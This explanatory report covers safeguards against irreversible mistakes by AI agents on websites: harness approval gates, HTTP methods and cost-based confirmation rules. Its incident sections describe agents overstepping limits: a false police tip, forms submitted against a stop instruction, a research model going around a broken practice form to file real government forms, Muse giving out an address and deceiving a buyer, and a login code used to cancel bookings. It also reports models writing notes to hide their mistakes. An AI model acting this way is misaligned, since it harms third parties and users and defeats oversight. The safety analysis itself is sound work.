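# Protecting against irreversible actions by AI agents on websites and software built for people

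## How agents use websites and software made for people

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions in a browser or other software. A person types a request, such as booking a table or cancelling a gym membership, and the agent opens the site, reads it, fills in the fields and presses the buttons. Meta launched an agent for the general public, Muse, in September 2026. OpenAI offers Dots, and Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, an extension that works inside the user's own browser. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* cites a poll of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention firm, in which 68 per cent reported using an agent for a personal task at least once a week. Respondents may have interpreted the word "agent" very broadly.

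AI agents buy, book, send, cancel and file things on pages designed for people. They sometimes make mistakes, and some of those can't be undone. There are four main options for preventing these irreversible mistakes. The software around the model could block a dangerous click, developers could train the model to stop by itself, companies could rebuild their websites with agents in mind, or a service could protect its users in the same way whether a person or an agent is clicking. Which of these can work depends a lot on what information is available to each party at the moment of the click. The concern here is honest error by an agent working for a legitimate user, though pages can also carry hostile instructions that hijack an agent.

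### The agent's cycle

The model never touches the page. Between the two sits the harness, the software that passes the model the screen, carries out its actions and can block or delay them. On the far side is the service, meaning the website or program the agent operates, together with whoever runs it. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation for developers, the cycle goes like this:

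1. The model receives the user's request and asks for a screenshot, which the harness takes and sends.
2. The model replies with an action, for example a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down.
3. The harness performs the click, and the page changes: a menu opens, or a form goes off to the server.
4. The harness returns the result, often with a new screenshot, and the model chooses again. The cycle ends when the model answers in words and requests no further action.

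OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same loop. A second version replaces the screenshot with a text description of the page's structure. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the harness passes the model lines such as `button "Search" [ref_4]`, and the model responds with a request to click ref_4. An example in the documentation of Playwright, a tool for automating browsers, has a button with the label "Submit" and the reference e12, but nothing to indicate what the service will do after the click. A screenshot also shows the surrounding text and the button's colour, which help only to the extent that the page's designer used them to explain what the button does.

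The model can also send several actions at once, such as clicking the search box, typing a word and pressing Enter, and the harness runs them in order. Because one batch can complete a multistep action, Anthropic's documentation tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to make that check before each individual action. It also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, so an early error can affect the rest of the task.

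One step in the sequence is the commit step, the click or keystroke after which the service carries out the action. Pages don't mark it in any standard way. The first "Cancel" button takes effect immediately on some sites, while on others it opens a form that asks for a reason, and only a second "Cancel" button completes the cancellation. If pressing Enter submits a form, the commit step may be the third action in a batch that began with a harmless click.

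### What the server receives

When a click submits a form, the browser sends the server a request in HTTP, the protocol of the web. The request contains an address, the contents of the fields and usually a session cookie, a token that the site gave the browser at login. The server uses the cookie to find the account, then carries out the request. A standard request has no field that shows whether a person or an agent clicked.

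In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to fill in a three-field form on test sites they had built. They counted a visit as successful when the server received the form data and the session cookie, as it would from a person. Alex Nahas created WebMCP, a draft browser interface that lets a web page offer structured tools to an agent. He says a login identifies the user but does not show which agent is acting or what that agent may do.

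Where the browser runs makes some difference. According to Anthropic's installation guide, Claude in Chrome controls the user's own browser through a permission that Chrome normally grants to debugging tools. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents on the user's machine share the user's network address, and that an extension of this kind can inherit the user's cookies. Muse uses a browser on one of Meta's machines, so its requests come from a different network. Even so, Meta's engineers wrote that Muse's visits appear to every website as the user's own activity, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*.

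Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026), citing the security vendor Cequence, describes new automated traffic that reached a large phone company's sites the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It signed in, passed multi-factor login, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, while appearing to come from an ordinary desktop browser. A browser update made the agent's traffic identifiable, because human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while this traffic went from almost none to around 98 per cent in 48 hours. That pattern was visible only across many browsers, so it would have been little help to a server deciding whether to honour one particular click.

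Most agent visits don't include a click that commits the user to an action. In a Cequence sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85 per cent consisted of reading pages or comparing products. Committing clicks occur in the remaining visits, about one in seven, in which the agent went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account.

Some agents identify themselves to websites. Google's cloud-run agent has done so since March 2026 and is trying out cryptographically signed requests, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*. Fayolle and colleagues also observed signatures from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. In *A Tale of Three Agents*, a late-2026 test by the vendor Fullstory, only Anthropic's Claude Duet gave its name. In November 2026, Meta and the software company Sierra released Poppy, a protocol that lets agents identify themselves. In *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is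 the Work*, Fullstory expects some agents to keep using the ordinary front end without doing so.

A site can also try to detect agents from their behaviour. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students doing the same tasks on an instrumented website. The agents' pointers jumped to each target with no path in between, and their typing was far too fast and regular for a person. A classifier using only such behaviour separated the agents from the students, and from one another, almost perfectly, but it had been trained on those same agents and tasks. On a kind of task absent from its training, its F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding technical details of the browser brought it back above 0.93. The set of agents also keeps changing. OpenAI's Atlas, one of the seven, stopped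 working in August 2026.

Ordinary websites have nothing like that instrumentation. Wang and colleagues also turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, whose services about a fifth of websites use, and these fully blocked only one of the seven agents. The claim that a service cannot tell when an agent is using it is therefore about right for a typical website, but too strong as a general rule. A service that recognises an agent also needs to know what its user has authorised. Biometric Update notes that websites can increasingly identify agents, but not necessarily which actions the people behind them authorised.

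### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can easily put things back as they were, as when a shopper takes an item out of a basket. It is compensable if nobody can undo it but someone can make up for it, and the usual example is a purchase that the shop will refund. It is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with a reasonable amount of money or effort, as when a stranger has read someone's home address.

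OpenAI used a rougher version of this scale for Operator, an early agent released in January 2025, grading actions by their potential harm and by how easily someone could reverse them. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could fix eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

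The model is long out of date and 100 prompts is a small sample, so the error rate is weak evidence about current agents. The five cases are more useful because they went wrong in such different ways. The email could not be recalled once someone had read it. The labels would be easy to restore from a record of which messages carried them, but presumably nobody had kept one. Anyone could correct the reminder, but that would help only before the dose was due. The money spent on the food order could probably be recovered, if the restaurant gives refunds.

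Whether an action can be undone depends on the rules of the service and on what other people do next. A "Submit" button on a tax site may save a draft, or it may file a return with legal force. If a hotel allows free cancellation until Thursday, the customer owes money for the booking from Friday, even though the page and button haven't changed. Other people can also make an action harder to undo, as when a seller ships a parcel or a colleague forwards a message. Some of these conditions may appear near the button, in a terms document three clicks away, or nowhere.

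### The clue in the HTTP method

The web has one official marker for consequential requests, the method named in every HTTP request. Following a link normally sends a GET request, which asks for information, while submitting a form typically sends a POST request, which may send an email or make a permanent change, as thoughtbot's *http safety doesnt happen by accident* explains. Under the 1997 HTTP/1.1 standard, GET should only retrieve information, so that browsers can present other methods in a special way and make the user aware of a possibly unsafe action. This resembles an approval gate, where the harness or model stops and asks the user before a commit step. A harness could perhaps apply the same idea by pausing at every POST.

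An agent that paused before every POST request would pause far too often. Sites use POST for plenty of harmless things, including searches too long to fit in an address. This practice is common enough that IETF's draft *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposes a new method for it, and the draft describes POST as only "potentially" unsafe. A site may also use POST both to save a draft of a form and to file it, in which case the agent can't tell the two requests apart by their method.

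The harness would also miss some changes made through GET requests. The next sentence of the HTTP/1.1 standard says that nobody can ensure a GET request has no side effects. "Safe" describes what the browser is asking for, and MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* points out that the server can still change its records. Usually the server only adds a line to a log, but on a carelessly built site an ordinary link can delete a record or end a subscription.

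The model rarely receives a request's HTTP method. In Anthropic's browser tool, the function that lists a page's requests is off by default, and when a developer turns it on, it lists requests the browser has already sent. A GET request is decent evidence that a step is harmless, but a POST request is only weak evidence about whether a step is harmful.

### Cancelling a clinic appointment

In a hypothetical example, a patient has two appointments at the same clinic, physiotherapy on Tuesday and a specialist on Thursday. She waited four months for the specialist. Her back has improved, so she tells her agent, "Cancel my clinic appointment this week, I'm feeling better," meaning the physiotherapy. The agent opens the clinic's site, where she is already logged in, picks the specialist appointment, clicks "Cancel", and then clicks "Confirm" on the next page.

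The second click is the commit step. The clinic's software frees the slot and texts the first person on the waiting list, who accepts six minutes later. At lunch the patient reads the agent's summary and phones the clinic, but the next free slot is in four months.

If nobody had been waiting for a slot, the receptionist could have restored the booking in a few seconds. The cancellation may still have been reversible for six minutes, but it became irreversible when a stranger reasonably accepted the slot by text message. The clinic could then take the slot back only by cancelling the stranger's booking, as the agent had cancelled the patient's, and the condition "at acceptable cost" is meant to rule that out. The mistake is still compensable if the specialist agrees to stay late one evening.

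At the moment of the second click, the information lay like this:

| | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which appointment she meant; how long she waited; how much a delay would hurt | That the agent chose the specialist; that the click is happening now; perhaps that a waiting list exists |
| Agent | Her one-sentence request; the text and buttons on the page | Which appointment she meant; the waiting-list rule, unless the page states it; whether "Confirm" is final |
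| Harness | The click the model wants, with its label or coordinates; the site's address; the outgoing request, if the developer built it to look | What the click means under the clinic's rules; anything about her wishes beyond her message |
| Service | A valid login; the appointment; the waiting list and how quickly slots go; whether staff can restore a booking | Whether a person or an agent clicked; what the patient asked for |

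The patient knew which appointment she meant, and the clinic knew that the slot would be gone within minutes. Either fact might have prevented the mistake, but neither was available to the agent or the harness, the only parties that could detect the click before it happened.

### The long tail

The clinic is typical of the long tail, the many small, old or specialised services that no agent developer has studied individually. Agents have better access to large businesses. Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* describes two tiers. Muse launched with direct connections to dozens of partners and to Shopify's catalogue of shops, and OpenAI claims that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. For everyone else, the agent opens a browser and works with whatever is on the page.

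According to Nahas, the vast majority of services never built a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to AI models, and have no reason to, because they already have a website. He is promoting an alternative, but this claim is hard to argue with. A developer can test a big airline's site to find out which button completes a booking, but nobody is going to run such tests for every dentist, allotment society and municipal permit office.

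Agents also use software outside the web. Anthropic's computer use tool gives the model an entire desktop with a mouse and keyboard, so it can operate accounting packages, stock-control programs and payroll systems that only a few people in a company know how to use. Many firms reach their older systems through a remote-desktop window, which shows a picture of another computer's screen. Anthropic notes that such windows often contain no elements the harness can list, so the model has to click by coordinates. The harness can then check only the labels visible in the image. There may also be no web request to inspect, since a desktop program can write straight to a database.

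Internal systems add another difficulty because their designers could count on trained staff. In a ledger program, for example, a button marked "Post" permanently enters a transaction in the books. To correct a mistake, an accountant makes a second entry that cancels the first, and both stay on the record. The designers had no reason to explain this on the screen because the company teaches it to new accountants.

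## Recorded mistakes on ordinary websites

The clinic appointment was hypothetical, but agents made several real mistakes of the same kind in 2026. Some happened in a developer's own tests on live websites, and others to people who had given an agent a small chore. The cases differ in the agent's instructions, which click or message was the commit step, the safeguards in place, why those failed, and how much anyone could fix afterwards.

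### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes things Claude models did during tests and internal use. One of its four categories is the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the cases came from a review of model transcripts that began in July. The review first focused on cybersecurity tests and later included tests that use the live web.

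In one of those tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. No user had asked for anything. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, and submitted it at 11:27 pm on 18 July. It ended the message by asking to be contacted but left the name and contact fields blank (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

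Press accounts differ on what the instructions had forbidden. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says the model was told to fill in forms up to the final stage without submitting them, so the tip would have been a plain breach of instructions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes a sentence from Anthropic's report, according to which the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". The instruction to stop before submitting came from another test of the same model, which UA.News seems to have confused with this one.

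The model's instructions didn't ban submitting forms, so it had to judge for itself whether this form counted as "destructive". Submitting a tip deletes nothing and costs no money. To see the harm in a made-up tip, the model had to consider who would read it and what they might do next, such as questioning an innocent person. It sent the police a false witness statement but left the contact fields blank, possibly because it took the rule against personal data literally.

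Once the form was submitted, only the police's own spam filtering and review could keep the false tip from reaching an investigator. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the tip went to spam and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center for review. Officials did not explain why. The empty name and contact fields may have contributed, in which case a false tip with those fields filled in could have got through. The police also said that a person normally reviews each tip before it leads to further action, UA.News reports. But a reviewer would have struggled to recognise this one as false, because it described a vague sighting and left nobody to call back.

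The police found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that it had gone no further, so there was almost nothing to repair. If a detective had followed it up, the department could have dropped the lead later, but it couldn't have recovered the time or undone an interview with a wrongly suspected person.

A correction would also have come late, because Anthropic didn't find the submission until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. (ITmedia and UA.News give 8 October, the day company representatives met the police.) The department called the delay "unacceptable". According to the police, Anthropic shut down the automated test and added another validation step for future tests.

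### Two more tests with real forms

In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did have an order to stop before submitting the online forms it completed. In several cases it submitted the form anyway because, according to Anthropic, it expected one more confirmation page. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that this happened on a government website that Anthropic did not name.

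This is the same difficulty as with the two kinds of "Cancel" button, because the first "Submit" is final on some sites but not on others. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the model was trying to follow its instruction but misidentified which click was the commit step. Clearer wording would hardly have helped, because "do not submit" could hardly be clearer. A stricter rule, such as never pressing a button at the bottom of a form, would have prevented the error but also left the agent stuck on the first page of any multi-page form.

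The only safeguard evident in this case was the instruction, which depended on the model correctly predicting what an unfamiliar page would do. When that prediction was wrong, nothing in the harness stopped the click.

In the third case, an unreleased research model had the task of filling in a practice version of a government form. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the practice version sometimes failed to open or closed by accident. The model then went to the real government website and submitted the real form, several times in the same evaluation.

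The commit step was again a click on a submit button. The click may have been correct for the practice page, but the agent was on the real agency's live site. A person checking only the button's label, or even the contents of the form, might have seen no problem. The practice copy protected the agency only while the agent was using that copy, and the test apparently did not block access to the live site.

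Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude gets around a restriction when it should have given up on the task. The term describes the research model's behaviour well, but not the two Haiku cases. Haiku wasn't working around an obstacle when it wrote the police tip, and in the other test it apparently thought it had not yet reached the point where it should stop. Training a model to give up when a page is missing could therefore fix the research model's behaviour without changing Haiku's.

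How far these filings can be undone depends on the agencies. According to UA.News, the New York Times cited anonymous sources as saying that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, and that the department did not process them. These applications may be from one of the two tests just described, but that is a guess because Anthropic did not name the agencies. If the applications had been complete, officials might have spent time on 20 applicants who did not exist. The same mistake could do more damage if an agent were acting for a real applicant, because the false or incomplete statement would be in that person's file.

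### How Anthropic and the government responded

Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring work. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That should prevent more stray filings from those tests. Products can't use the same fix, because agents need the live web for tasks such as booking a table.

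Anthropic also built tools to detect and block unsafe actions on the web, and in a test on the reported cases they blocked every one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like and the next mistake may look different. The result also means little without a count of how many harmless form submissions the tools blocked, since a tool that blocked every submission would have passed the same test while making the agent useless.

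Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for getting around the limits of their tools. It is also extending its alignment training, which had concentrated on coding, to web search and computer use. According to the Tribune, Anthropic believes that alignment training alone may not prevent unintended actions, and that restricted access and continuous monitoring are also needed.

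Trump administration officials said on the day of the report that AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, Ghaffary writes. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force described the incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, while Anthropic stressed that they had "minimal real-world impact".

A duty to notify would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police passed before Anthropic noticed anything. The duty could have shortened only the remaining nine. An organisation that doesn't know what its agent has submitted can't warn anybody, and neither can a private user who never reads the agent's activity log.

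### A keyboard for sale in Toronto

As an experiment, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, with an asking price of 15 Canadian dollars. When he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, he gave it "always allow" permissions, according to the Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

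The Guardian spoke to both Robb and the buyer, a man identified as Usman. Its account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), and the screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* give this sequence for one Saturday in late September:

- Usman asks whether the keyboard is still for sale and gets an immediate "Yep still available!" The two sides agree on a price, and Muse sends him Robb's address. He says he will come between 8 and 10 pm.
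- At about 9:15 pm he reaches the building with his wife and daughter and sends several messages.
- At 9:27 pm he receives the reply "Yep I'm here!", although Robb is not available and knows nothing about the visit.
- At 9:38 pm he leaves and gives Robb a negative rating.
- About an hour later he receives an apology from Robb's account, with the excuse that the seller "got tied up". Muse wrote that too.

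Robb found out late that night, when Muse reported that the pickup had gone wrong. Usman had believed throughout that he was writing to Robb.

The conversation contained two commit steps, accepting the offer and sending the address. A seller can back out of an accepted offer, though this annoys the buyer and may lead to a bad rating. Sending the address became irreversible as soon as Usman read it. Both steps were ordinary chat messages, sent in the same way as "Yep still available!", so a permission to send messages on Marketplace covers all of them.

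Muse had safeguards. According to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*, Meta says the agent asks permission for sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. It also keeps a record of its activity, lets users adjust the permissions for each connected service, and runs behind a separate security layer named Sentinel. The permission request is an approval gate, which Robb switched off for this purpose by choosing "always allow". EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) likewise traces the pickup to a standing message setting. The activity record could help only after the agent had acted.

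Robb says he expected Muse to check with him before it gave out his address or accepted an offer, whatever he had allowed. He lost the chance to decide which buyer got the address and when, though one could argue that "always" covered these actions and that a seller who enters a pickup address presumably wants buyers to have it at some point. A person who approves a harmless first reply to a stranger is probably not thinking about the tenth message. Mint makes a similar point, that permission to run a conversation is different from approval of every decision within it.

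The standing permission allowed Muse to send messages, but it doesn't explain why the agent told Usman that Robb was at home. Muse also seems to have suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum price he had set for another item, which went against a specific instruction. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press and did not comment further.

Muse later wrote to Robb, "I never asked for consent." This message is weak evidence of what caused the mistake, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without any record of the cause. NDTV Profit points out that the screenshots do not show why the agent acted as it did. A published log would establish the cause. Without one, the "always allow" explanation is better supported, since Robb says he learned of it after the event and Meta had contacted him to go through what went wrong.

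Most of the damage could be made up for, and Robb and Usman made amends. But Usman still knows where Robb lives, and Robb can't change that without moving. As Robb said, it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable. He told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. Muse promised to check, but a promise in a chat is much weaker protection than a software check that requires his approval. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

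### Store credit, a dinner and a login code

In September 2026, Business Insider reported on Instinct, another agent that runs errands for its users. In one case, Instinct bought a bikini with store credit. Card purchases triggered a link for the user to approve the payment, but store credit did not involve a card. The commit step, placing the order, was essentially the same with either payment method.

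The safeguard covered only one means of payment, so it did not catch a purchase made another way. Loyalty points, gift vouchers and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions could all create the same gap. A developer could add a check for each, but would have to anticipate each one. The purchase was compensable if the shop accepted returns, although the refund might well be in credit, since the user had paid that way.

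Instinct also booked a dinner that the user didn't want, at a restaurant that charges guests who fail to appear. Making such a booking can be free, so there may be no payment to check at the commit step. A user who notices the mistake early can easily cancel without being charged, but one who notices it the morning after the dinner owes the fee, and the restaurant has kept a table empty.

In the last case, Instinct read a login code from a user's email and used it to cancel event bookings. A service sends such a code to check that the person logging in controls the mailbox. Instinct had access to the mailbox, so it could pass the check as easily as the user could. The check worked as designed but gave no protection, because it did not test whether the user intended to cancel. The cancellation was the commit step, and by then the service had every technical reason to treat the request as its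 customer's. As with the clinic's waiting list, getting the places back would depend on the organiser and on whether anyone else had taken them.

A login code would be a weak check on this kind of mistake even if users always typed it in themselves. Entering it would show that the user wanted to get into the account, but not which bookings they meant to cancel.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

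The evidence for these incidents varies in strength. The Philadelphia police confirmed the false tip from their own records. The other two form cases rest on Anthropic's account, although a company has little reason to invent embarrassing stories about its own product. In the Muse case, the Guardian interviewed the buyer and, according to EconoTimes, reviewed messages from the exchange, so the case does not depend on Robb's word alone, though his intent when he granted the permissions does. The Instinct cases appear to rest only on the users' accounts, which are good enough reason to take the gaps seriously but weaker evidence of exactly what each user had asked for.

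Even complete evidence about each incident wouldn't show how often agents make such mistakes, because calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts. ITmedia reports that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. "Several" wrong submissions would be alarming in 20 runs but might be a rare fault in 5,000. The Guardian reported three million downloads of Muse, but that figure doesn't show how many sales the agent handled or how many addresses it gave out with the seller's permission.

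When OpenAI published six incident reports of its own in September, it also warned that these were individual cases and not a measure of frequency, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. One of the reports does include rates. It describes instances of a model that had written themselves notes with instructions to hide mistakes. OpenAI found such notes in 2.15 per cent of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It could calculate these rates because it had also counted the summaries without such notes, and there is no similar count for the form and Marketplace incidents.

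Publicly known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection drawn mostly from public documents, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. A company that searches its transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, so these counts are a poor basis for comparing how often Anthropic's and OpenAI's models misbehave. The collection says that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

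Consumer cases are also reported selectively. Robb's case became news because a stranger was standing outside his building and because Robb makes content about technology for a living. If an agent enters the wrong date on a permit application, the applicant may not notice for months, and may then blame the permit office or their own memory. Newspapers also don't report routine successes, such as an agent selling a keyboard without incident. Because both failures and successes go unreported, the published cases can't show whether the true rate of mistakes is high or low.

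## The case for safeguards in the agent's software

Every wrong form, message and booking in those cases passed through a harness, the ordinary code that carries out the model's actions, before it reached a service. The model can only propose a click. If the harness blocks it, the click never reaches the service, even if the model wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow. On this view, the harness is the best place to stop an irreversible mistake.

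The harness receives each action before the service does, when the action is still easy to stop. Its developer also knows for certain that an agent is acting, whereas the operator of a typical website can only guess. Most importantly, safeguards in the harness work on websites that never change. When a developer releases a better check, it can protect users within a day on the websites of a dentist, an allotment society and a permit office, without any of those organisations doing anything. Getting the same protection by rebuilding websites would require a huge number of organisations to cooperate, and most of them have no particular reason to.

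A check in code can also work when an instruction fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted forms despite instructions not to because it misjudged what the button would do. A harness that paused at every form button would have been annoying, but it wouldn't have depended on the model's guess. The research model that went from a practice form to the real government site would have been even easier to stop. OpenAI advises developers to list the sites an agent may visit and the actions it may take, and block everything else. If the list had included only the practice site, the harness would have refused to open the real one.

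Developers have to do some work before the harness can check every action. In one arrangement that OpenAI describes, the model writes a short script, which can click many buttons, and the harness runs it. A check that only examines the script in advance could easily miss a click that can't be undone. The developer can instead put the check inside the function that performs a click, so that every click goes through it.

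### An approval gate, step by step

Suppose the clinic patient's agent has an approval gate, and it has reached the clinic's last page with the specialist appointment selected instead of the physiotherapy. A full gate would work like this:

1. The model proposes a click on "Confirm". The harness holds the click.
2. The harness classifies the action, using clues such as the button's label, the text around it and the form it belongs to. The category should depend on what the click does. Instinct's check depended on the means of payment, so it missed a purchase with store credit.
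3. The harness compares the action with the user's instruction. Simple rules can enforce a spending limit, and a second model can handle looser wording. Here the word "cancel" in her request fits, but "my clinic appointment" fits two bookings.
4. The harness lets the click through, blocks it or asks the user. In this case it should ask, and the question needs the details: "Cancel Thursday's specialist appointment? You also have physiotherapy on Tuesday." A bare "Continue?" would probably get a yes.
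5. Once she answers, the harness checks the page again. She may have taken twenty minutes to reply, and by then the clinic's site may have logged her out or changed what it displays.
6. The harness performs the click she approved and nothing more. Her approval doesn't extend to booking a replacement appointment.
7. The harness verifies the result with a new screenshot. If the page reports the wrong date, it tells her immediately, since she may have only six minutes to phone the clinic.

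The last step could use another model as a judge. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest giving this model the user's goal, the intended action and the page that followed, and asking whether they fit together. They warn that the model's judgments can vary between runs and that every check adds a delay. Because the check runs after the click, it can limit the damage from a mistake but can't prevent the mistake.

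The timing of the question matters too. OpenAI tells developers to have the agent do all the safe work first and ask immediately before the risky action. A user who approves a whole task at the start doesn't yet know, for example, which appointment the agent will pick. OpenAI counts typing personal data into a form as sending it, so the agent has to ask before it types. This is sensible because a page's scripts can transmit the contents of a field before anyone presses "Submit".

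OpenAI also allows one question to cover several risky actions if they are imminent and well defined. By contrast, Matt Robb's "always allow" setting for Muse covered offers that nobody had made yet.

### When to interrupt the user

A gate that asks about everything would soon be useless. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives worry that people who have to approve every small action will start approving by reflex. A harness therefore needs some way to decide which actions deserve a question. A simple rule is to ask when

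p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, L is the loss that would remain after any recovery, and c is the loss from interrupting the user. If the harness acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the loss is c, assuming the user reads the question and answers correctly. Asking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c.

The figures below are invented, with c set at £0.50 for half a minute of someone's attention.

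| Action | p | L | p × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order £60 shoes with free returns | 5% | £4, for the trouble of sending them back | £0.20 | No |
| Order the same shoes in a final sale | 5% | £40, after selling them on for £20 | £2.00 | Yes |
| Send a home address to a buyer | 2% | £500 | £10.00 | Yes |
| Cancel an appointment when nobody is waiting for the slot | 20% | £2, for a phone call | £0.40 | No |
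| Cancel an appointment when someone is waiting | 20% | £400, for four more months of waiting | £80.00 | Yes |

The two pairs of shoes have the same price and perhaps the same button, so a rule such as "ask above £50" would treat them alike even though their refund terms differ. For the same reason, L has to be the loss after recovery. A large payment that the bank will reverse may deserve less attention than a small message that nobody can take back.

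The harness can't tell whether the clinic has a waiting list, but it can use an average. If someone is waiting at one clinic in ten, the expected L is 0.1 × £400 + 0.9 × £2, or £41.80, and p × L is £8.36. The harness should therefore ask the user, even though the question will turn out to be unnecessary nine times out of ten. This approach protects users without information about each service's rules, but it interrupts them more often.

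The rule can be rearranged to give the highest chance of error at which the harness should act alone, which is c ÷ L. For the home address, this is £0.50 ÷ £500, or 0.1 per cent. The harness should therefore act alone only if there is at least a 99.9 per cent chance that the user wanted to send the address. I doubt that any developer can estimate p that precisely for an unfamiliar page.

For severe actions, asking every time is simpler, and OpenAI's guide recommends roughly that. Its "always confirm" list includes payments, deletions, messages to third parties and medical-care actions, so it would probably cover the clinic. For a login or a file upload, permission in the user's original request can be enough, because an explicit request makes p small. The user has to take over for the final step of changing a password.

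L and c are both easy to set too low. L has to include other people's losses. A false police tip causes the sender no loss, so a harness that counted only the user's loss would let it through. Delay counts toward c as well as annoyance. If the user is asleep when a cheap fare is about to expire, they may miss it while the agent waits for an answer. Each question also raises c for later ones, because people stop reading them.

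### The controls in current products

OpenAI used a rough version of this reasoning when it graded the actions of Operator, its early agent. Operator could search for shoes and go to the checkout, but it needed the user's confirmation to complete the purchase, send an email or delete a calendar event. OpenAI trained the model itself to ask for confirmation. Some tasks, such as trading stocks, were off limits. On email sites and other sites where mistakes could do more harm, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

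Operator and the Atlas browser are no longer available. OpenAI moved Atlas's agent functions into ChatGPT and its Codex app, according to its article *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The current controls are documented in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Axios and PPC Land describe what Meta has announced for Muse.

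| Agent | Asks the user about | Standing permissions | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial, legal or account commitment | For each website: ask, approve automatically or always allow | Progress in the chat; the user can take over the browser |
| Claude in Chrome | Each action in manual mode; in automatic mode, some of the actions its safety check blocks | "Always allow" for a website, with exceptions | Manual mode |
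| Gemini in Chrome | The plan at the start, then sensitive steps | Permission to sign in to a site | Steps in a side panel; the user can take over |
| Muse | Sensitive actions, such as sending mail or completing a purchase | Read or write access, limited by service, task, transaction or period | A record of past and planned actions |

The products treat the commit step differently. ChatGPT asks the user before it makes a payment, and Muse asks before it completes a purchase. When Google launched its agent in January 2026, the user had to press the final "buy" or "post" button personally, according to 9to5Google (2026). Under Anthropic's guide, Claude may not make purchases, create accounts, or permanently delete files or messages, whatever the user's settings. A ban prevents more mistakes than a confirmation prompt does, but it leaves the user to finish the task.

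User takeover is a middle option, in which the agent does the tedious part and a person takes the commit step. The harness then doesn't have to interpret a "yes" in a chat window. The user also sees the real page, including any small print the agent left out of its summary. This may well be the most sensible arrangement for an unfamiliar government form, though it removes much of the appeal of delegating the task.

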